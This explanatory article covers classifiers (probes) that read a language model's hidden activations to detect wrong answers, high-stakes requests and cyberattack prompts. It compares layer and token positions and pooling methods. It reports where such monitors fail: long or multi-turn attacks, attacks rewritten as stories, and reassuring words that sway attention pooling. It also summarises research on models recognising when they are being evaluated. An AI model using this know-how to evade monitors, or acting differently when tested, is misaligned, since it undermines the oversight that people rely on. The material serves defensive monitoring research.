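# Classifiers that read a language model's activations across layers and tokens

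## What is an activation tensor, and what does a classifier do with it?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and predicts the next piece. Most current models are transformers, neural networks that process text through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every piece of the text. Users don't see these numbers, but whoever runs the model can record them. For about a decade, researchers have trained small classifiers on these recordings, at first to predict the grammatical properties of words, and later to predict whether a statement is true, an answer contains an error, or a request is harmful.

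An activation tensor is the complete set of a language model's activations for one text. Most classifiers read only a small part of it. Some newer ones read far more, and the main question is whether this helps them detect anything that a simpler classifier would miss.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Before a transformer processes a text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the tokenizer for Meta's Llama 3 models averages 3.94 characters per token on a sample of English, so a 100-token answer is a short paragraph of about 400 characters.

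The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) called its embedding, and the layers then modify that vector one after another. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe what a layer does. It has an attention step, which moves information from one token to another, and a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. Neither part overwrites the token's vector. Each computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. Its value for one token after one layer is a hidden state. Writing h(ℓ, n) for the hidden state of token n after layer ℓ:

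h(ℓ, n) = h(ℓ−1, n) + attention output + feed-forward output

So h(ℓ, n) equals the token's embedding plus everything that layers 1 to ℓ have added for that token.

Neighbouring layers tend to hold similar hidden states because they differ by only one layer's contribution. Elhage and colleagues point out that information persists in the stream unless a later layer removes it. In a model that writes from left to right, attention lets a token's hidden state carry information about the text before it but not the text after it. The individual numbers in a hidden state need not mean anything on their own, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the model's weights to match, and get exactly the same behaviour. It therefore makes sense for a classifier to look for a direction, meaning a weighted combination of all the numbers, rather than a single informative number.

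### The activation tensor

An activation tensor A is a block of numbers containing every hidden state for one text. Its shape is L × N × D, where L is the number of layers, N the number of tokens and D the number of features in each hidden state. It can be pictured as a grid with layers along one side and tokens along the other, where each cell, or layer–token position, holds one hidden state of D numbers. The name comes from *Beyond Token Probes*, in which Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2025) define the tensor over the tokens of the model's response and note that the same definition extends to the prompt. They record each hidden state after the feed-forward step and the addition that follows it.

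The smallest Llama 3 model has 32 layers and 4,096 features. For a 100-token response, the grid has 32 × 100 = 3,200 positions, and the tensor has 3,200 × 4,096 = 13,107,200 numbers. A classifier that reads one position uses 4,096 of these numbers, or about 0.03%. In the largest Llama 3 model, which has 126 layers and 16,384 features, a 100-token response has 12,600 positions and about 206 million numbers.

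These tensors are awkward to store. At two bytes per number, the tensor from the small model takes 26 megabytes. Bar-Shalom and colleagues use 10,000 training examples for each dataset, and storing tensors of this size for that many responses would take about 260 gigabytes. The shape also varies, because N changes with every text and L and D change with the model.

### The linear probe

A probe is a small classifier that someone trains on hidden states. The simplest useful one is linear. It takes one hidden state h and computes

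p = σ(w·h + b)

where w is a vector of D learned weights, b is a single learned number, and w·h means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the products. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1, so that a sum of 0 becomes 0.5 and a sum of 2 becomes 0.88. One can read p as the estimated probability that the text has the property in question. With 4,096 features the probe has 4,097 parameters, against billions in the model it reads.

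To train the probe, a researcher collects texts with labels, say y = 1 for a wrong answer and y = 0 for a correct one, runs each text through the monitored model (the language model whose behaviour the probe is to classify) and records the hidden state at the chosen position. An optimiser then adjusts w and b to reduce the average cross-entropy loss,

−y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

which is near zero when the probe is confident and right, and grows without limit as it becomes confident and wrong. The monitored model's own weights stay fixed throughout. The problem is also convex, as Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, observe, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. That makes a linear probe cheap to fit and easy to reproduce, which is a large part of its appeal as a baseline.

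### Four ways to read the grid

A classifier can read activations from one layer at one token, one layer at all tokens, all layers at one token, or all layers at all tokens. For the 100-token response above, these options give the classifier very different amounts of input.

| What the classifier reads | Hidden states | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, one token | 1 | 4,096 |
| All layers, one token | 32 | 131,072 |
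| One layer, all tokens | 100 | 409,600 |
| All layers, all tokens | 3,200 | 13,107,200 |

A classifier can read more of the grid without having more parameters. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard probe that applies the same weights w to every token's hidden state at one layer and averages the scores. Because the scoring is linear, averaging the hidden states first and then scoring the average gives the same result. The probe still has 4,097 parameters. Reducing many vectors or scores to fewer is called pooling. The baseline for more elaborate classifiers is a linear probe on either one position or one layer's pooled tokens.

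A classifier that gives each of the grid's 13 million numbers its own weight works badly. With a training set of 10,000 labelled examples, it would have over a thousand weights per example, so it could memorise the examples instead of learning a pattern that holds elsewhere. It would also have no weights for token 101 of a longer response. Classifiers that read both axes therefore need to shrink the grid or share weights across it. ACT-ViT, by Bar-Shalom and colleagues, does both by treating the grid like an image.

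Choosing the position for the one-position baseline can require testing many positions in the grid. Bar-Shalom and colleagues train a separate probe for every layer at each of six token positions (the first three and the last three), then keep the one that does best on held-out validation data. For a model with 32 layers, this means comparing 192 probes. The chosen probe then reads the same layer and token position in every response.

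### What monitoring means

Monitoring means running a classifier alongside a deployed model and scoring its traffic as it arrives. Bar-Shalom and colleagues score the model's responses for errors, while Kramár and colleagues score users' prompts for requests that would help with a cyberattack. When a score passes a threshold, the operator can stop the response or send the case to a slower, more careful check. This kind of monitoring requires "white-box" access, meaning the operator can record the model's hidden states, which customers who rent the model over the internet usually can't do.

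The main alternative is a text classifier, which reads only the words and is often a language model itself. It needs no access to the monitored model's internals, so it can check the output of any model. However, Kramár and colleagues note that checking every interaction with a second model of similar capability could double the cost. A probe adds only its own small calculation, because the monitored model has already computed the hidden states that the probe reads. Google DeepMind now uses probes in user-facing versions of Gemini. An earlier comparison, *Activation Monitoring*, found that simple probes were competitive with strong text classifiers and that the errors of the two were uncorrelated. If that holds generally, running both would catch cases that either one alone would miss.

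Other methods use only the model's output probabilities. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and some providers reveal some of these probabilities. *Detecting LLM Misbehaviors from the Inside Out with Deep Learning on Structured Data*, by Fabrizio and Guy, two of ACT-ViT's developers, calls this the "gray-box" setting and reports that in March 2026 ChatGPT exposed only the top 20 values per token. The simplest method averages the probabilities of the tokens the model produced, on the theory that a model tends to be less certain when it is wrong.

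The probability a language model assigns to a sentence is a poor guide to whether the sentence is true. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) gives an example from OPT-6.7b, an open model from Meta. The model assigned a probability of about 3 × 10^(−10) to "Humans don't need water" and about 7 × 10^(−16) to "H2O is water, which is essential for humans". The false sentence was roughly 400,000 times more probable, largely because it is shorter. A classifier on the model's hidden states gave the false sentence a 3% chance of being true and the true one 90%. This pair of sentences is only an illustration, and multiplying token probabilities is about the crudest way to use those probabilities. Fabrizio and Guy argue that the full distribution at each step holds information about the model's uncertainty that the probability of the chosen token leaves out.

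### How researchers score a classifier

Suppose a classifier scores ten answers, four of them wrong. The wrong answers are the "positives", the cases it should flag, and they get scores of 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30. The six correct answers get 0.70, 0.55, 0.25, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. Someone has to pick a threshold to turn these scores into decisions, and most of the usual measures depend on that choice.

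| Measure | Meaning | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate (recall) | Share of wrong answers that the classifier flags | 3/4 = 0.75 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| False positive rate | Share of correct answers that it flags | 2/6 = 0.33 | 0/6 = 0 |
| Precision | Share of flagged answers that are wrong | 3/5 = 0.60 | 2/2 = 1.00 |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 0.67 | 0.67 |
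| AUROC | Chance that a random wrong answer outscores a random correct one | 21/24 = 0.875 | 0.875 |

The F1 score is the same at both thresholds, although one produces two false alarms and the other produces none. That difference would matter a lot to someone who has to deal with the alarms.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which many papers shorten to AUC and multiply by 100) needs no threshold, so it is convenient for comparing classifiers, and Bar-Shalom and colleagues use it. It is the fraction of pairs of one wrong and one correct answer in which the wrong answer has the higher score. Here there are 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs, and the wrong answer has the higher score in 21 of them, so the AUROC is 21/24 = 0.875. Random scores would give 0.5, and a value of 1 means that every wrong answer scores higher than every correct one.

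But a classifier with a good AUROC can raise mostly false alarms. If there were a hundred times as many correct answers, with the same spread of scores, and the same four wrong ones, the AUROC would stay at 0.875. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier would flag 3 wrong answers and 200 correct ones, so precision would fall to 1.5% and F1 to 0.03. Real traffic is often this imbalanced, since most requests are harmless. For that reason, Kramár and colleagues judge their probes by false positive and false negative rates (the latter is one minus the true positive rate) at a fixed threshold, and weight false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily.

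### From measuring instrument to detector

Probes began as a way to study neural networks. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the idea to 2015, when Köhn and, separately, Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers on word vectors to predict linguistic properties. A year later, Alain and Bengio attached linear probes throughout image-recognition networks. They compared the probes to thermometers, which take readings at many places without affecting what they measure. In one network, ResNet-50, a probe on the raw image got 99% of validation cases wrong. The error fell almost steadily with depth, to 31% at the last block of layers.

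A layer can only transform what it receives, so no later layer can hold more information about the image than an earlier one. The information does, however, become easier for a linear classifier to extract in later layers. A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent, since it may be there in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract. In a transformer, the limit on information applies to a whole layer. A single token can still gain information from one layer to the next, because attention brings it in from other tokens, so a probe's result can depend on both the layer and the token it reads.

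Belinkov explains in a review that a successful probe shows a correlation between hidden states and a property, but not whether the model uses that property to produce its output. The probe may even have learned to compute the property itself. Hewitt and Liang check for this by training the same probe on random labels, which it can fit only by memorising. Linear probes tend to do much worse on random labels than on real ones, while more flexible probes often do well on both, which makes their success on real labels harder to interpret.

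An operator who uses a probe to detect wrong answers does not need to know whether the model uses the signal, as long as the signal keeps working on new texts. The correlation problem remains, because a probe that relies on an incidental cue in its training data will fail when the cue disappears.

Azaria and Mitchell were among the early researchers to use hidden states in this way, and designed their test with that danger in mind. They assembled 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, such as cities, animals and chemical elements, then trained a classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth. The two monitored models, OPT-6.7b and LLAMA2-7b, both have 32 layers and 4,096 features. The classifier was a small nonlinear neural network with about 1.1 million parameters, and it read the final token's hidden state at one layer. At the best of the five layers they tried, it averaged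 71% accuracy for OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLAMA2-7b, against 50% for guessing. Asking OPT-6.7b directly, with a few worked examples in the prompt, gave 54%. They also ran a version of the random-label check. The classifier fitted only 62.5% of the shuffled training labels, compared with 86.4% of the real ones, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the result.

The paper's title overstates the experiment, which used true and false statements but involved no lying. The results were also weaker on 245 statements that OPT-6.7b had written. A probe on layer 28 had an AUROC of 0.76, but its accuracy at the default threshold of 0.5 was only 64% because it classified too many statements as true. Azaria and Mitchell then used 30% of the statements to choose a new threshold of about 0.88, which raised accuracy on the rest to 71%. Their plans for future work included combining several layers and using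 the hidden states of every word in the statement instead of only the last.

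## At which layers and tokens does the signal appear?

Azaria and Mitchell tried five layers and one token, which left most layer–token positions untested. Later researchers tested more positions by training a separate linear probe at each one and comparing the scores. The signal tends to be strongest in the middle or later layers, and it depends heavily on the token. The best position changes with the model and the task, which is the main argument for classifiers that read all layers and tokens, though that argument has some gaps.

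### How the heatmaps work

To test one combination of layer and token, such as layer 14 and the first token of the response, a researcher fits a linear probe to the hidden states there and measures its AUROC on held-out responses. Repeating this for the other combinations produces a heatmap, where the colour of each cell shows how well a linear probe can do when it reads only that hidden state.

The token axis is harder to define than the layer axis because responses differ in length. Token 40 might be in the middle of one answer and past the end of another. The token axis therefore has to use positions that exist in every response, such as the first token, the last token, or the token that contains the answer.

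### The tokens of the exact answer

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, mapped where the signal appears in four models from the Mistral and Llama 3 families, using ten datasets. They let the models answer freely, whereas many earlier studies had forced very short answers. In a response such as "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", only "Hartford" determines whether the answer is correct. Orgad and colleagues call such words the exact answer tokens, meaning the tokens that, if changed, would change whether the answer is correct, ignoring anything the model writes afterwards.

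In the heatmap for Mistral-7B-Instruct, AUROC is high right after the prompt, falls as the model writes, and peaks at the exact answer. It rises again towards the end of the response but stays below that peak. The table gives the probes' AUROC for two models on trivia questions (TriviaQA), sentences with an ambiguous-looking pronoun (Winobias) and arithmetic problems (Math), using the best layer for each token.

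| Token that the probe reads | Mistral, TriviaQA | Mistral, Winobias | Mistral, Math | Llama 3, TriviaQA | Llama 3, Winobias | Llama 3, Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Second-to-last token | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Last token | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Last exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

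The exact answer token scores 0.02 to 0.18 higher than the last token. Some of the other combinations show no gain. For the base version of Mistral-7B, which has no instruction training, the exact answer token scores 0.78 on Movies (questions about which actor played a character) and the last token scores 0.79. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the exact answer token scores 0.84 and the end of the question scores 0.88.

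A probe at the end of the question works even though the model has not yet written any of the answer. Orgad and colleagues suggest that the hidden state at this point encodes the model's general ability to answer the question. But the probe gives every attempt at the same question the same score, even when some attempts are correct and others are wrong.

Finding the exact answer in a response takes a separate step. When a question had a small set of possible answers, Orgad and colleagues used simple rules. For open questions, they searched the response for the reference answer. If it wasn't there, they prompted Mistral-7B-Instruct up to five times to copy out the short answer, checked that its output occurred in the response, and dropped the question if every attempt failed. An operator who monitors live traffic has no reference answer, so each open-ended response would need at least one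 extra call to a language model. That removes much of the appeal of a probe, which otherwise adds almost no computation. An extractor that uses less compute might be feasible, however. In a trial on 1,000 TriviaQA samples, the four models extracted the exact answer from their own responses 95% to 99% of the time, and Orgad and colleagues propose training a smaller system for the job.

On open questions, the procedure also uses a text search to locate right answers but a language model to locate wrong ones. If the two methods tend to mark the end of the answer at different points, the probe gets a cue unrelated to truth. This cue probably doesn't explain the whole effect, because the gain also appears on Winobias, where the answer is one of two professions and simple rules should find it whether it is right or wrong.

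*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) extends the idea to the prompt. For a question about the capital of South Carolina, it defines "South Carolina" and "capital" as exact question tokens, alongside the exact answer token "Columbia". Someone would also have to locate these question tokens separately in every text.

### The best position changes with the model and the task

Bar-Shalom and colleagues avoided the extraction problem by using only the first three and last three tokens of each response. They made 15 heatmaps, covering the instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on five datasets. On Movies, the best position for Mistral was layer 14 at the first token of the response. Probes trained at that position in Llama and Qwen scored about 0.07 AUROC lower than probes at each model's best position. Those best positions were near the end of the response, in Llama's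 middle layers and Qwen's final layers.

On this dataset, it is enough to always read the last token and choose only the layer separately for each model. This loses less than 0.01 on Mistral and nothing on the other two models. It works less well on other datasets. The table compares the first and last tokens, again with the layer chosen separately for each. HotpotQA consists of questions that require combining several facts, with or without supporting documents, and IMDB asks whether a film review is positive or negative.

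| Dataset | Mistral-7B, first / last | Llama-3-8B, first / last | Qwen2.5-7B, first / last |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.800 / 0.768 | 0.801 / 0.811 | 0.754 / 0.871 |
| HotpotQA | 0.827 / 0.779 | 0.790 / 0.780 | 0.804 / 0.806 |
| HotpotQA with documents | 0.658 / 0.668 | 0.622 / 0.706 | 0.648 / 0.750 |
| Movies | 0.756 / 0.749 | 0.758 / 0.836 | 0.867 / 0.932 |
| IMDB | 0.976 / 0.950 | 0.936 / 0.805 | 0.818 / 0.938 |

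On IMDB, a classifier that reads the last token instead of the first scores 0.13 lower on Llama and 0.12 higher on Qwen. One possible reason is that the models give their answers at different positions, so the first token is sometimes the exact answer and sometimes part of a preamble.

*HALP* (Kogilathota, E G and colleagues, 2026) found similar variation in eight vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Small nonlinear probes tried to predict errors before the model wrote anything. They read the last image token and the last question token at five depths, and were also tested on the average output of the image encoder. The last question token was best in seven of the eight models, with AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.93 at the final layer. In the eighth, FastVLM-7B, it reached only 0.61 there, and the best result was 0.71, from the image token halfway through the network. The abstract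 describes visual features as dominant in Qwen2.5-VL, but the detailed results give 0.79 for those features and 0.915 for the question token.

The best layer for the question token also varied by model. Gemma-3 scored highest at the final layer, with 0.935, while Molmo reached 0.937 halfway through and 0.919 at the end. Kogilathota and colleagues used the same 2,000 validation examples to pick the best position and to score it, with one random seed, so a gap as small as Molmo's may not replicate, though FastVLM's is more likely to.

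The best layer can also depend on which token the probe reads. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, compared readings taken just before the answer with readings at the answer's second-to-last token, in three sizes of Qwen3. In the largest model, which has 64 layers, the median best layer was 53 for the earlier reading and 57 for the later one. In the two smaller models it was the same for both. The dataset made more difference than the token. For readings before the answer, the median best layer was 58% of the way through the network for trivia, 69% for school mathematics and 83% for medical exam questions. Each median summarises only three cases, so the general pattern is more reliable than the exact depths.

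Token position can matter even more when the target is something other than errors. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, 2026) tested whether hidden states distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary users' messages. They built their probe from 16 pairs of prompts, one announcing a real user and the other an AI evaluator, by averaging the difference between each pair's last-token hidden states. All six models had at least one layer with an AUROC above 0.7. In Nemotron-49B, however, the AUROC was about 0.8 in the earliest layers and near chance after that. When Heidari and colleagues averaged the probe's score over all tokens instead, the middle layers also separated the two kinds of prompt, so someone who read only the last token would have wrongly concluded that those layers lacked the information.

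In the Olmo models, the last-token score fell below 0.5 at several layers, which means the probe ranked the prompts in reverse. A reversed ranking still contains information, so the problem there was applying a direction learned from 16 artificial pairs to real prompts. A low score in a heatmap can therefore reflect the probe's training data as much as the position.

### Does this mean a classifier should read the whole grid?

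An operator can handle much of this variation without reading more of the grid. Each model needs a new linear probe anyway, and the operator can choose a new position when training it. Variation between tasks is a bigger problem, because the operator often can't tell in advance which task a user will bring. The clearest problem for a fixed position is that the best position can change from one response to the next within a single task. Exact answers appear at different positions in different responses, which is a good reason to read many tokens. The heatmaps don't show whether the best layer also changes between responses, because each cell summarises a whole test set.

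Nor do they show whether two good positions hold different information. Neighbouring hidden states in the residual stream differ by only one layer's contribution, so a probe with weights w gives

w·h(ℓ, n) = w·h(ℓ−1, n) + w·(contribution of layer ℓ)

If the last term is small, the two layers give nearly the same score to every response. Both would look good in a heatmap, but reading the second would add almost nothing. Bar-Shalom and colleagues rely on this similarity in ACT-ViT. They apply one learned matrix to every layer's hidden states because, they argue, residual connections keep the features consistent across layers.

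Averaging the scores from two positions helps less when those scores are correlated. Suppose that each position has an AUROC of 0.80, with normally distributed scores that have the same spread for right and wrong answers. Let ρ be the correlation between the two positions' scores among answers of the same kind. Averaging multiplies the separation between right and wrong answers, measured in standard deviations, by √(2/(1 + ρ)). If ρ = 0, the AUROC rises to 0.88. If ρ = 0.9, it rises only to 0.81, and averaging 32 such layers, with every pair correlated at 0.9, also gives 0.81.

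Tokens are probably less redundant than layers, because information passes from one token to another only through attention. For Mistral on TriviaQA, a linear probe scored 0.71 on the last token and 0.85 on the exact answer token. Either attention didn't carry all of the signal to the end of the response, or the signal arrived in a form that the probe couldn't fully extract. Training a classifier on several positions together and comparing it with the best single-position classifier would directly test whether the positions complement each other.

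Searching many positions also makes the best one look better than it is. Suppose all 192 positions in a heatmap of 32 layers and six tokens have a true AUROC of 0.80. If they are scored on 100 right and 100 wrong answers, each estimate has a standard error of about 0.03, and the highest of 192 independent estimates would average about 0.89. With 1,000 answers of each kind, it would average about 0.83. The real inflation is smaller because neighbouring positions tend to make the same errors.

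Choosing the position on one set of responses and scoring it on another removes this inflation from the reported score, but the choice can still be wrong. Bar-Shalom and colleagues used 2,000 validation responses to choose a position for Mistral on Movies. They chose the last token, although the first did slightly better on the test set. The Movies test set has 7,857 responses, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap of 0.07 between models.

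Heidari and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate, from 0 to 3, how far each model's output showed awareness of being tested, and looked for the layer where the probe's score correlated best with that rating. As another safeguard, they ran the same search with random directions. The probe's highest correlation in any model was 0.19, in Qwen3-32B, where a random direction reached 0.13. In four of the six models, the random direction had a higher correlation than the probe.

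The probe could tell test prompts from ordinary ones but was a weak predictor of which outputs would mention a test. Adding the probe's direction to the hidden states during generation still raised the average rating by 0.2 to 1.5 points, depending on the model. The direction can therefore influence what a model writes, even though its normal variation explains little of the output.

Orgad and colleagues found a related mismatch for wrong answers, where the hidden states contained information about correctness that the model's usual choice of answer did not reflect. They sampled 30 answers to each question and used a probe at the exact answer token to choose among them. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points for some types of question on which the model was usually wrong or inconsistent.

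## How can a classifier combine the tokens of one layer?

If a classifier reads every token at one layer, its designers don't have to know in advance where the exact answer or the harmful request will appear. The classifier then needs a rule for combining the token scores into one score for the whole text. The choice of rule matters most on very long texts, where an unsuitable one can make the classifier miss nearly every attack.

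### Six pooling methods

Let s(n) = w·h(ℓ, n) be a linear probe's score at layer ℓ for token n in a text of N tokens. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025) compares six ways to combine these scores. In each case, the function σ then converts the combined score into a probability.

| Method | Pooled score |
|---|---|
| Last token | s(N) |
| Mean | (1/N) Σ s(n) |
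| Maximum | the largest s(n) |
| Softmax-weighted mean | Σ a(n) s(n), where a(n) = e^(s(n)/τ) / Σ e^(s(m)/τ) |
| Attention pooling | Σ a(n) (v·h(ℓ, n)), where a(n) = e^(q·h(ℓ, n)) / Σ e^(q·h(ℓ, m)) |
| Maximum of rolling means | the largest average of s over any T consecutive tokens |

A last-token probe works only if the monitored model's attention has carried the evidence to the end of the text. The mean weights all tokens equally, so a short harmful passage in a long text has little effect on the average. If the classifier takes the maximum instead, the result depends on a single token.

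The softmax-weighted mean lies between the mean and the maximum. Its weights a(n) are positive and add up to 1, and tokens with higher scores get more weight. The temperature τ controls how much more. As τ approaches zero the result approaches the maximum, and as τ grows it approaches the mean.

Attention pooling uses two learned vectors. The query vector q determines how much weight a token gets, and the value vector v determines what the token contributes. A token can have a high value and still barely affect the result, which is impossible with the softmax-weighted mean. Attention pooling needs twice as many learned weights as that method, or 16,384 for a model with 8,192 features.

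The maximum of rolling means is the highest average score over any window of T consecutive tokens. Several high scores must occur close together to raise it much.

### A worked example

Suppose a 1,000-token text contains a harmful 20-token passage in the middle. Each token in the passage scores +4, and each of the other 980 tokens scores −1. A harmless text of the same length has one token at +4, perhaps the word "emergency" in a question about an emergency exit, and 999 tokens at −1. With b = 0 and a threshold of 0.5, a classifier flags any text whose pooled score is positive.

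| Method | Harmful text | Harmless text |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | −1 | −1 |
| Mean | −0.90 | −0.995 |
| Maximum | 4 | 4 |
| Softmax-weighted mean, τ = 1 | 2.8 | −0.35 |
| Softmax-weighted mean, τ = 5 | −0.74 | −0.99 |
| Maximum of rolling means, T = 20 | 4 | −0.75 |

The mean ranks the two texts correctly, but their mean scores differ by less than 0.1. If ordinary tokens averaged −0.9 in one text and −1 in another, that difference alone would hide the harmful passage. The maximum detects the passage but also flags the harmless text.

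In the softmax-weighted mean with τ = 1, the harmful tokens get 20e^4 / (20e^4 + 980e^(−1)) = 75% of the weight, so the pooled score is 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 1 ≈ 2.8. McKenzie and colleagues used τ = 5, which would give a negative score in this example. Training can compensate for a high temperature by increasing the probe's weights w, which spreads the scores further apart.

The result for attention pooling depends on q. If q·h is 5 higher for the harmful tokens than for the rest, they again get 75% of the weight and the pooled score is 2.8. If q gives the stray token in the harmless text no more weight than the other tokens, that text scores −0.995. But the probe has to learn from its training data which high-scoring tokens to ignore.

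The rolling mean depends on the window length. The 40-token window that McKenzie and colleagues used would score 1.5 on the harmful text, because half of the best window lies outside the passage. A 200-token window would score −0.5 and fail to detect the passage.

### The comparison on high-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to detect conversations in which a model's answer could have serious real-world consequences, such as requests for medical advice. Every probe read layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B. GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 training examples in pairs, with one high-stakes and one low-stakes situation in each. The test data came from six existing collections, including doctor–patient dialogues, tool-use transcripts, social media posts about mental health and prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. Half of the examples in each test set were high-stakes.

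Attention pooling, the softmax-weighted mean and the plain mean did best, with similar scores. The attention probe had a mean AUROC of 0.916 over the six test sets, compared with more than 0.99 on held-out synthetic text. McKenzie and colleagues chose it as their main probe because it scored highest on the development data, at above 0.95, but the softmax-weighted mean did slightly better on the test data. They plot the six methods' scores without printing them, so the exact gaps are unclear. The last-token probe was consistently poor. With little training data, the plain mean was the best of the top three.

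In a summary of the work, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues suggest that the last-token, maximum and rolling-mean probes did worse because they rely on a small part of the text, while the stakes of a situation depend on its wider context. The maximum and rolling-mean probes did nearly as well as the better probes on the doctor–patient dialogues, where a few specific words may be enough, but that test set has only 86 examples. The comparison is also a weak test of rolling means on short texts, because the red-teaming prompts average 23 tokens and most are too short for the 40-token window to slide.

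Attention pooling can also give too much weight to the wrong words. In one example, the value vector gave "jammer" a high score, but the query vector put most of the weight on "research" and "purposes", so the probe classified the request as low-stakes. An attacker could exploit this by adding reassuring words. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe detected only 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language-model classifier. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend using probes as a first filter, followed by a slower check.

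### Why probes trained on short texts fail on long ones

The test sets in that comparison have average prompt lengths between 23 and 804 tokens. Kramár and colleagues needed probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which accepts prompts of about a million tokens. Their training set had 3,175 examples, nearly all short. The short attack prompts had fewer than 10,000 tokens, while the harmless long prompts in the test data averaged more than 900,000. They made long attack prompts by placing a harmful request before, after or between large amounts of public code.

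The worked example shows what goes wrong. In a text of 900,000 tokens, the same 20-token passage raises the mean from −1 to only −0.9999. Attention pooling has a similar problem, because its weights must add up to 1 over the whole text. If q·h is higher by g for each of k harmful tokens, their total share of the weight is

k e^g / (k e^g + N − k)

With k = 20 and g = 5, the passage gets 75% of the weight in a 1,000-token text and 0.3% in a 900,000-token text. For the passage to get half the weight, the gap g must be 3.9 in the shorter text and 10.7 in the longer one. Short training texts don't require a gap as large as 10.7, so a probe trained on them may never learn it.

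The maximum has the opposite problem, since every extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. Suppose each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring high enough to trigger one, independently of the others. A harmless text of 1,000 tokens then has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, and one of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance.

### Probes for long prompts

Kramár and colleagues tested several ways around these problems. One, which comes from earlier work at Anthropic, trains an ordinary mean-pooled linear probe and changes only how it combines scores in use. It keeps an exponential moving average,

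E(n) = 0.5 s(n) + 0.5 E(n−1)

and takes the largest value. This average has a very short memory. In the worked example, the stray token raises it from −1 to 1.5, which is enough to flag the harmless text.

Kramár and colleagues' own designs first pass each hidden state through a small two-layer neural network, which produces a shorter vector y(n). Their MultiMax probe has several value vectors, known as heads. It finds the highest-scoring token for each head and adds up the results:

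Σ over heads of max over n of (v·y(n))

Their other main design, the max of rolling means attention probe, applies attention pooling inside a sliding window of 10 tokens. For a window ending at token t, it computes

Σ a(n) (v·y(n)) / Σ a(n)

with both sums running only over the window, and then takes the largest result. Text outside the window can't dilute the score, however long the prompt is. A stray token can still dominate its own window if q gives it a high weight, so the design keeps some of the maximum's weakness.

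The table gives error rates as percentages. Kramár and colleagues trained every probe except the one in the last column on short texts, and picked each threshold using short validation texts. "Benign security" means harmless requests or conversations about cybersecurity, which are easy to mistake for attacks.

| Test data | Linear, mean | Linear, moving average | Attention | MultiMax | Rolling attention | Attention, trained on long texts |
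|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harmless texts flagged* | | | | | | |
| Short, ordinary | 1.05 | 1.01 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Long, ordinary | 0.5 | 13.55 | 0.0 | 7.76 | 1.23 | 1.17 |
| Short, benign security | 11.41 | 16.78 | 10.07 | 4.70 | 6.71 | 7.04 |
| Multi-turn, benign security | 8.20 | 75.41 | 3.28 | 3.28 | 11.48 | 4.92 |
| *Attacks missed* | | | | | | |
| Short | 13.69 | 11.37 | 9.98 | 15.31 | 8.58 | 9.40 |
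| Long | 99.13 | 1.73 | 87.88 | 0.4 | 3.03 | 1.34 |
| Multi-turn | 63.32 | 5.41 | 35.91 | 30.50 | 26.25 | 29.34 |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.48 | 2.95 | 2.40 | 5.17 | 2.41 | 3.33 |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 47.56 | 14.15 | 43.39 | 44.78 | 42.46 | 35.50 |

The mean-pooled linear probe missed 99% of long attacks, and the attention probe missed 88%. Kramár and colleagues write that attention pooling triggers too often on long texts, but their attention probe raised no false alarms and missed most attacks, which is the pattern dilution would produce.

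The two linear probes give the clearest evidence that pooling is responsible, because they share the same training. Replacing the mean with the moving average cut the share of long attacks missed from 99% to under 2%, but raised false alarms on long ordinary prompts from 0.5% to almost 14%. Similarly, when Kramár and colleagues took a probe trained with attention pooling and used the maximum instead, it missed no long attacks but flagged 44% of harmless long prompts. So the hidden states of a long prompt still contain the signal, but it is hard to extract without also picking up stray high scores.

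Among these probes trained on short texts, rolling attention best balances missed attacks against false alarms on long texts. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a classifier, missed twice as many long attacks (6.06%) but flagged fewer harmless long prompts (0.7%). The test favors a small window because each long attack is a self-contained request surrounded by unrelated code. A 10-token window might do much worse on an attack whose evidence is spread over a whole document.

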